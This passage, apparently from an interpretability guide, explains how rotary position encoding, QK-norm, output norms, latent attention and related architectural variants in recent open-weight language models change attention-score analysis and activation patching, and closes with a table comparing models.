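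Moving a whole stream vector to another position affects GPT-2 and rotary models differently. Suppose an experimenter replaces the vector at position 9 with the one from position 5, and a previous-token head attends from position 10. In GPT-2, the moved vector still contains the position vector for 5, so the head may no longer attend to it as the previous token. A rotary head computes the key from the moved vector and then rotates it for position 9, so the head's bias toward the previous token still applies.

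To move a word from position 5 to position 9 in GPT-2 without its position information, the experimenter can subtract the position vector for 5 and add the one for 9. This is exact at the input to the first layer but approximate later, once heads and MLPs have processed the position vectors. A rotary model doesn't need this correction, although a vector moved from a later layer can still contain position information that attention has written. It also contains information about its old neighbours, such as which token preceded it.

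A related problem arises when the prompts differ in length. Suppose the source prompt has three extra tokens at the start, so the token at position 9 in the target prompt is at position 12 in the source. Later tokens also shift by three, so the offsets between them don't change. A GPT-2 vector from the source prompt contains the position vector for position 12 instead of position 9, while an unrotated key from a rotary model needs no adjustment.

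A key patched after rotation keeps its position from the longer prompt. Relative to the query at position 10, the key from position 12 would be two tokens ahead, and the previous-token head's score would be $\cos(-2-1) = -0.99$ instead of 1.00. Patching both the query and the key after rotation would restore the correct offset, since both come from the longer prompt. Extra tokens in the middle of a prompt are harder to handle because they change the offset between every query after them and every key before them.

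If padding at the start of a shorter prompt is masked but still shifts the position numbers, it changes GPT-2's output but not a rotary model's.

### A head that reads bracket types

When a model rotates only some of a head's coordinates, each attention score is the sum of a part that depends on the offset and a part that doesn't, so an analyst can examine the two separately. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets and identified 26 of its 144 heads and MLPs as part of the circuit. Five of these are heads that read which type of bracket the model has to close, including head 1 in layer 14.

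This head has 64 rotated and 192 unrotated coordinates. The unrotated coordinates seem better suited to finding the matching bracket, because it may be 2 or 50 tokens back and a preference for one fixed distance can't find it. But Ji and colleagues also found that the residual stream comes to encode the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, with the $R^2$ of a linear probe rising from 0.034 to 0.684 during training. A query that contains this distance could, in principle, have an angle that makes the rotated coordinates favour the right token.

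An analyst could find out which part the head relies on by computing its attention from each set of coordinates alone and counting how often the highest weight falls on the matching bracket. Replacing that bracket's key with the key from the same position in another prompt would test the effect of content alone, because the rotation angle stays the same.

To test the role of content in the residual stream, Ji and colleagues removed the subspace that encodes the open brackets from the components that write it. The model's accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. The circuit as a whole therefore depends on stored information about the open brackets, but this test doesn't separate the rotated from the unrotated coordinates of any one head.

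Llama-style models rotate all query and key coordinates, so the attention score can't be split into rotated and unrotated parts. The closest equivalent is to sum the score separately over the slowly rotating pairs and the quickly rotating ones. This split is less clean because the slow pairs also rotate over long distances.

### Position in relevance propagation

Bakish and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that existing layer-wise relevance propagation methods for transformers ignore the position encoding. The resulting explanations leave out the relevance of a token's position, and the total relevance at the input no longer matches the total at the output. Bakish and colleagues treat each input as a pair of a token and a position, and give propagation rules for learned, sinusoidal and rotary encodings. They report better explanations than earlier methods on text and images, including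 tests on Llama 3.

If a token's embedding in GPT-2 contributes 2 to an output and its position vector contributes 1, a relevance map that shows only the embedding's contribution omits a third of the total.

Rotation is different, because for a given position it is a fixed linear map. Let $q$ be the query before rotation, $q' = R(i)\,q$ the query after it, and $f$ the output. Gradient-times-input gives

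$$q^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial q} = q^\top R(i)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial q'} = q'^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial q'}$$

The rotation step therefore loses no relevance, but it assigns all of it to the token's content and none to its position. The rules of Ali and colleagues treat attention weights as constants, so no relevance even reaches the queries, the keys or the rotation. Such a method can show which words a head copied, but not that the head attended to them because of their position.

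A claim about how much position contributed to an attention score has to specify the baseline score used for comparison. The one-pair previous-token head has its peak score of 1.00 at offset 1, where the derivative with respect to the offset is zero. A gradient would therefore assign position no importance at the distance for which the head is tuned. Position accounts for 0.46 of the total if the baseline is the score at offset 2, and for nearly all of it if the baseline is the average over many offsets, which is close to zero.

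## Normalised queries, unrotated layers and other current variants

Many open-weight models released since 2025 change parts of the Llama-style block that the formulas above depend on. Some of these changes break another GPT-2 assumption, and others make one valid again.

### Normalised queries and keys

QK-norm applies an RMSNorm to every query and key after the projection and before the dot product. Without it, queries and keys can grow during training until the attention scores saturate the softmax and training becomes unstable (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, 2026). Qwen3 adds QK-norm to keep training stable, according to the Qwen3 report (quoted in *The novelty exposed*, 2026). It also drops Qwen2's query, key and value biases. In Gemma 3, QK-norm replaces Gemma 2's soft cap (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025).

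Let $G_Q$ and $G_K$ be diagonal matrices that hold the gains of QK-norm. With the input norm's gain folded and $\epsilon$ left out, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top G_Q\, R(-\Delta)\, G_K W_K\, x_j}{\|W_Q x_i\|\;\|W_K x_j\|}$$

The numerator is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each stream vector when the other is fixed. The whole score is not bilinear, because each divisor depends on a complete query or key.

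The divisor of the block's input norm cancels because it shrinks $W_Q x_i$ and its length by the same factor. In a Llama block, a component that lengthens the stream lowers a head's scores even if the head's queries and keys don't read it, whereas with QK-norm it leaves the scores unchanged up to $\epsilon$. The component still shrinks the values, which don't pass through QK-norm. Query or key biases would prevent the cancellation, because the input norm doesn't scale them.

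With QK-norm, a component that the query reads can lower a score even if it is orthogonal to the key. Suppose a head has two coordinates and gains of 1, and the tokens are at offset 0. The key is (2, 0), and the query is the sum of a matching feature (2, 0) and an unrelated feature (0, 2). Without QK-norm, the score is 2.83 whether or not the unrelated feature is present. With QK-norm, adding the unrelated feature lowers the score from 1.41 to 1.00.

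To split such a score into feature pairs, an analyst freezes the lengths of the query and the key instead of the two stream divisors. The query's length is the same for every source token, so it changes how sharply the head attends but not how the tokens rank. The key's length can change the ranking because it varies from token to token.

Tao and colleagues tested whether models use key lengths by swapping them between texts at the same position while keeping the keys' directions. In language models with 190 million parameters, the swap raised the loss by 0.188 without QK-norm and by 0.00012 with it. Models appear to perform almost as well without this information, since validation loss at 7 billion parameters was 2.90 with QK-norm and 2.89 without. They also propose an alternative, QK-MAP, which builds queries and keys from sines and cosines of the stream's projections and reached 2.86.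 In such a model, no QK matrix would connect the two stream vectors.

QK-norm also limits how large a score can get. With gains of 1 and 128 coordinates, the maximum is $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$. If one token reaches it and all others score 0, that token gets 91% of the attention in a text of 8,192 tokens but only 7% in a text of about a million. A head that needs sharper attention must have larger gains or give the other tokens negative scores. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) notes that common implementations share one gain vector among all heads of a layer, so those heads also have the same maximum score.

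When queries are normalised, doubling $W_Q$ doesn't change any score, so the size of a head's query weights doesn't indicate how strongly it attends. The lengths of individual pairs also have to be interpreted differently, because every query has the same total length before the gains are applied, and a longer component in a slow pair leaves less length for the fast pairs.

### Gains before the rotation

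The gains can also change the distance at which a head attends most strongly. Suppose the two coordinates of a pair have query gains of 2 and 0.5. A query at 45 degrees in that pair is then at 14 degrees after the norm, 0.54 radians further behind the key. The offset at which the pair contributes most to the attention score grows by about half a token if the pair turns 1 radian per token, and by 54 tokens if it turns 0.01 radians per token.

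The gains therefore belong between the projection and the rotation, as in the formula above. An analyst can fold $G_Q$ into $W_Q$ for the numerator, but must compute the divisor with the original $W_Q$. If a model applied unequal gains to a pair's two coordinates after the rotation, its scores would depend on absolute position, because each gain would act on a different mixture of those coordinates at every position. A QK-norm without gains gives the same result before or after the rotation, since rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

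*SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes headwise QK-norm, which computes one divisor per head, from layerwise QK-norm, which computes one divisor for all heads together. The number of stored gains usually shows which type a model uses. With 32 heads of dimension 128, a layerwise norm has 4,096 query gains, while a headwise norm with gains shared across heads has 128.

Layerwise QK-norm makes heads depend on one another. If 32 heads have queries of equal length and one query grows tenfold, the shared divisor doubles, which halves the scores of the other 31 heads. Patching one head's query before this norm therefore changes the attention of the whole layer, while patching it after the norm affects only that head.

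### Normalised layer outputs

OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, moves the block's norms from the input of each layer to its output. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the block as

$$h = x + \text{RMSNorm}(\text{Attention}(x)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h + \text{RMSNorm}(\text{MLP}(h))$$

Together with QK-norm, this reduced a measure of gradient spikes from 0.108 to 0.069. Gemma 3 normalises the input and output of each layer.

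Let $o_h$ be what head $h$ produces through its output matrix, and $g$ the gain of the output norm. The head's actual contribution to the stream is

$$\frac{g \odot o_h}{r_{\text{out}}}, \qquad r_{\text{out}} = \text{RMS}\Big(\sum_{h'} o_{h'}\Big)$$

All heads in the layer share the divisor. If two heads produce (3, 0) and (0, 4) and the gains are 1, the first adds 0.85 to the stream's first coordinate. Deleting the second head raises the first head's contribution to 1.41. The numbers match the earlier example of a norm that reads from the stream, but here the change enters the stream and reaches every later layer.

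The OV matrix still shows the direction of a head's write before the gain, but not its size. To get the actual write, an analyst has to multiply by the output norm's gain and divide by its recorded divisor. Llama blocks have no output norm, so they don't need this correction.

A layer with normalised outputs also can't make its contribution to the residual stream small by producing a short vector. In a Llama block, if every head attends to a sink token with a small value vector, the layer adds almost nothing to the stream. An output norm would rescale that small sum to the usual length, unless it is so small that $\epsilon$ matters. A single head can still contribute little relative to the others.

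An analyst can't fold the gains of an output norm into the output matrix, because that would change the norm's divisor. If the gains differ, the existing weights can absorb only signed permutations of the residual stream, whereas those of a Llama-style model can absorb any rotation. Absorbing other rotations requires an extra matrix after each output norm.

OLMo 2's lack of an input norm also affects the MLP, making neuron activations depend on the stream's length as well as its direction. If the stream doubles in length, the activation of a neuron whose gate input was 2 grows by a factor of 4.5, while that of a neuron whose gate input was −2 shrinks to 0.6 of its former size. In a Llama block, the input norm would keep both activations unchanged.

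### Heads that rotate only some coordinates

If a head rotates only part of each query and key, its score has two parts:

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \underbrace{x_i^\top W_{Q,c}^\top W_{K,c}\, x_j}_{\text{unrotated}} + \underbrace{x_i^\top W_{Q,r}^\top R(-\Delta)\, W_{K,r}\, x_j}_{\text{rotated}}$$

The subscript $c$ marks the rows of the weight matrices that produce unrotated coordinates, and $r$ marks the rows that produce rotated ones. The unrotated part of the score behaves as in GPT-2, with one QK matrix for all offsets, and a key bias on these coordinates has no effect on the attention pattern. The rotated part depends on both content and distance. If the model also applies QK-norm over the whole head, the two parts share the same divisors, so a larger rotated part of the query shrinks the unrotated scores.

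Like GPT-J and Pythia, Qwen3.5 rotates only some of the dimensions in each attention head. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports that it rotates 25% of each head's 256 dimensions, with a RoPE base of 10 million.

Two models that each rotate 25% of a head's coordinates can use different frequencies. One convention calculates the frequencies from the number of rotated coordinates, so the 32 rotated pairs of a 256-dimensional head cover the full range from fast to slow. Gemma 4 instead uses p-RoPE in its global layers and keeps the fastest quarter of the full head's frequencies, as *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) describes. At a base of 1 million, the slowest rotated pair has a wavelength of about 4.1 million tokens under the first convention and 178 tokens under the second. An analyst who confuses the two would get the wrong frequency for almost every pair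 except the fastest.

### Latent attention with a separate rotary key

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention makes a similar split for a different reason. To save memory during text generation, the model compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector, the latent, and stores only that. The matrix that expands the latent into keys can merge with the query matrix in advance. A rotation between the two matrices would prevent this because it changes with the offset between tokens.

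DeepSeek-V2 therefore computes rotated queries and keys separately, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. In the notation of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a source token's vector $h_j$ goes through four steps:

1. $W^{DKV}$ compresses $h_j$ into the latent $c_j$.
2. $W^{UK}$ and $W^{UV}$ expand $c_j$ into each head's unrotated key and value.
3. $W^{KR}$ computes one rotary key directly from $h_j$, and all heads share it.
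4. Each head adds the score from the unrotated key to the score from the rotary key.

The content part has the fixed matrix $W_{Q,c}^\top W^{UK} W^{DKV}$, where $W_{Q,c}$ is the product of the two matrices that compute the unrotated query. The rotary part has half as many coordinates as the content part, so a head with 128 unrotated coordinates has 64 rotated ones.

DeepSeek-V3 also applies an RMSNorm to the latents, which adds divisors to freeze. On the key side, this norm cancels the input norm's divisor in the content part. The rotary key bypasses the latent, so it keeps that divisor. A longer residual stream vector at the source token can therefore weaken the rotary part of its score without changing the content part.

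All heads share the rotary key, so their positional behaviour can differ only through their queries. Patching that key changes every head in the layer. Patching the latent changes both the content keys and the values, so to test only where a head attends, an experimenter has to patch the expanded keys instead.

### Compressed entries in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4, from April 2026, replaces latent attention with two new kinds of compressed attention. The model merges the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, which serves as both key and value (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). It applies RMSNorm to each query head and each entry, and rotates only the last 64 coordinates. The output then needs the reverse rotation described earlier.

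Each such entry is a weighted sum of vectors from a group of tokens, with separate weights for every coordinate, so an attention weight on the entry belongs to the whole group. To attribute a score to one token, an analyst has to freeze the weights in the sum and the norm's divisor, then split the entry into each token's contribution. Every layer also keeps separate entries for the most recent tokens, so a head can still single out the previous token.

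DeepSeek-V4 also adds a learned sink term to the softmax denominator, so a head's attention weights can sum to much less than 1. This lets a head attend to almost nothing without a sink token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a newer form of compressed attention in 38 of its 40 layers.

### Layers without rotation

Some models omit position encoding from entire layers. Arcee AI's Trinity Large alternates three local layers, which attend only to a window of recent tokens, with one global layer. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) defines the final query as

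$$\hat q_{t,i} = \begin{cases}\text{RoPE}(q_{t,i}) & \text{in a local layer}\\ q_{t,i} & \text{in a global layer}\end{cases}$$

In Raschka, in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, SmolLM3 appears as a precedent for unrotated layers.

In an unrotated layer, each head again has a single QK matrix, apart from the divisors of QK-norm. Composition scores and eigenvalues can be computed without choosing an offset, and there is no difference between patching a key before and after rotation. If such a head prefers nearby tokens, it must be using position information in the residual stream. Earlier local layers can supply this information, since their heads can attend by distance.

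This arrangement suits the induction circuit because a rotated local layer can hold the previous-token head and an unrotated global layer can match content at any distance. A search for induction heads in Trinity Large could reasonably start in the global layers, although a local layer could also contain one that detects repetitions within its window.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 goes further and uses no rotation in any layer. According to the *Kimi K3* model card, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and 24 use latent attention. KDA is a form of linear attention that updates a fixed-size memory token by token. The SGLang project, which develops software for running language models, explains that Kimi K3 gets position implicitly from these updates, because the memory depends on their order. The KDA layers have no softmax attention pattern, so the score formulas here apply only to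 the other 24 layers.

The parameter names in Kimi K3's configuration file could mislead an analyst. As SemiAnalysis quotes it, the file sets `qk_rope_head_dim` to 64, which suggests 64 rotated coordinates, but also sets `mla_use_nope` to true, where "NoPE" means no position embeddings. A script that reads only the first value would apply a rotation that the model doesn't perform.

Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling has no rotary embeddings either. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of model diagrams and fact sheets, lists a learned relative-position bias instead. If that bias is a number added to the attention score, as in T5, each head again has one QK matrix for content.

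### Frequencies that differ between layers and between runs

A model can have more than one RoPE frequency table. Gemma 3 has five local layers for each global one, and uses a base of 10,000 in the local layers and 1 million in the global ones. In a 128-dimensional head, pair 32 has a wavelength of 628 tokens in a local layer and 6,283 in a global one. If the key is 1 radian ahead of the query in that pair, the pair's contribution to the attention score peaks 100 tokens back in the local layer and 1,000 tokens back in the global one.

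Local windows also limit which offsets matter. In the OLMo 3 design, three of every four layers use a 4,096-token window, so an analyst needs at most 4,096 QK matrices for a head in those layers. From position 4,096 onwards, counting from 0, these heads can't attend to the first token, so it can't be their attention sink.

Context extension with YaRN also changes the frequencies of a finished model, mainly those of the slow pairs. Peng and colleagues, who introduced YaRN in 2023, sort the pairs by how many turns they complete over the original context length. Their settings for Llama models are:

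| Turns over the original context | New frequency |
|---|---|
| more than 32 | unchanged |
| between 1 and 32 | in between |
| fewer than 1 | divided by the extension factor |

One example is a Qwen3.5-style head with 32 rotated pairs, a base of 10 million and an original context of 262,144 tokens. Extending its context by a factor of 4 leaves the 15 fastest pairs unchanged, partly slows the next 7 and divides the frequencies of the 10 slowest by 4. The original method also multiplies the scores by $(0.1 \ln 4 + 1)^2 \approx 1.30$. Code that builds this factor into the rotation applies it only to the rotated coordinates, which would change the balance between the rotated and unrotated parts of a score.

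Some models make context extension optional. Raschka lists Qwen3.8-27B with a context of 262,144 tokens natively and 1 million with YaRN, so the same weights can run with two frequency tables. A QK matrix computed for one setting may be wrong for the other, even on a short text. JetBrains' Mellum2 applies YaRN only to its full-attention layers, so the right table also depends on the layer.

Mistral Large 4's rotated layers use LeRoPE, which makes the rotation frequencies learnable, as the title of *LeRoPE* (2026) indicates. An analyst may therefore be unable to compute the frequencies from a base alone, and would then have to read them from the released weights.

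### Gates, convolutions and parallel streams

Several current models also change what happens around the attention score. Gated attention, as in Trinity Large, multiplies the averaged values by a gate before the output matrix. With $\gamma_i$ as the gate computed from the current token, the head's output becomes

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O\, \text{diag}(\gamma_i)\, W_V\, x_j$$

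The gate makes the effective OV matrix depend on the attending token. A gate value near zero can remove a coordinate that the plain OV matrix would copy. Freezing the gate at its recorded value makes the output additive again.

Short convolutions mix information from neighbouring tokens. Raschka describes a base model from the Marin project that applies a convolution of width 4 to the keys. If the convolution covers the current token and the three before it, each key already contains information about the preceding token. A single head could then perform induction without a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so not finding one wouldn't rule out induction.

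DeepSeek-V4 replaces the single residual stream with several parallel ones. If $X_l$ has one row per stream, then

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

where $A_l$ mixes the streams into one input for layer $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the output among them, and $B_l$ exchanges content between them. All three depend on the current input, so an additive analysis has to freeze them.

One part of the GPT-2 picture survives, because the design makes each column of $B_l$ sum to 1, up to numerical error. Adding up the rows of $X$ therefore gives

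$$\mathbf{1}^\top X_{l+1} = \mathbf{1}^\top X_l + (\mathbf{1}^\top C_l)\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

The total over all streams is still a running sum of layer outputs, each multiplied by a known number. But a layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams instead of this total, so two equal contributions can have different effects if they are in different streams.

### Recent open-weight models

The table covers only softmax attention layers. Its 2025 entries and the DeepSeek-V4 entry are based on the technical reports and code comparisons above. The other 2026 entries come mainly from Raschka's fact sheets, so an analyst should check them against the configuration file before computing scores. "Not listed" means the fact sheet gives no value.

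Two recent releases, Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4, are missing. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max as available only through an API, so there are no public weights to analyse. Raschka gives neither a licence nor a rotated share for GLM-5.4. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so each head in those layers works at two depths with the same weights.

Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes a recent trend towards rotation in local layers but not global ones, with Kimi K3 as an exception. Trinity Large and Muse Glimmer follow the trend.

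| Model | Norm placement | QK-norm | Rotated coordinates | Layers without rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, for comparison | input | no | all | none |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | output | yes | all | none |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | input and output | yes | all | none |
| Qwen3 (2025) | input | yes | all | none |
| Trinity Large (2026) | input and output | yes | all, in local layers | 1 in 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026) | input | yes, on queries and shared entries | last 64 of each head | none |
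| Gemma 4 12B (June 2026) | not listed | yes | all in local layers, a quarter in global layers | none |
| Inkling (July 2026) | not listed | yes | none, learned position bias | all |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | input and output | yes, without gains | all, in local layers | 13 of 52 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | not listed | not listed | some | none of 16 |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | not listed | not listed | share not listed, learnable frequencies | 18 of 72 |
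| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | not listed | not listed | none | all 24 |
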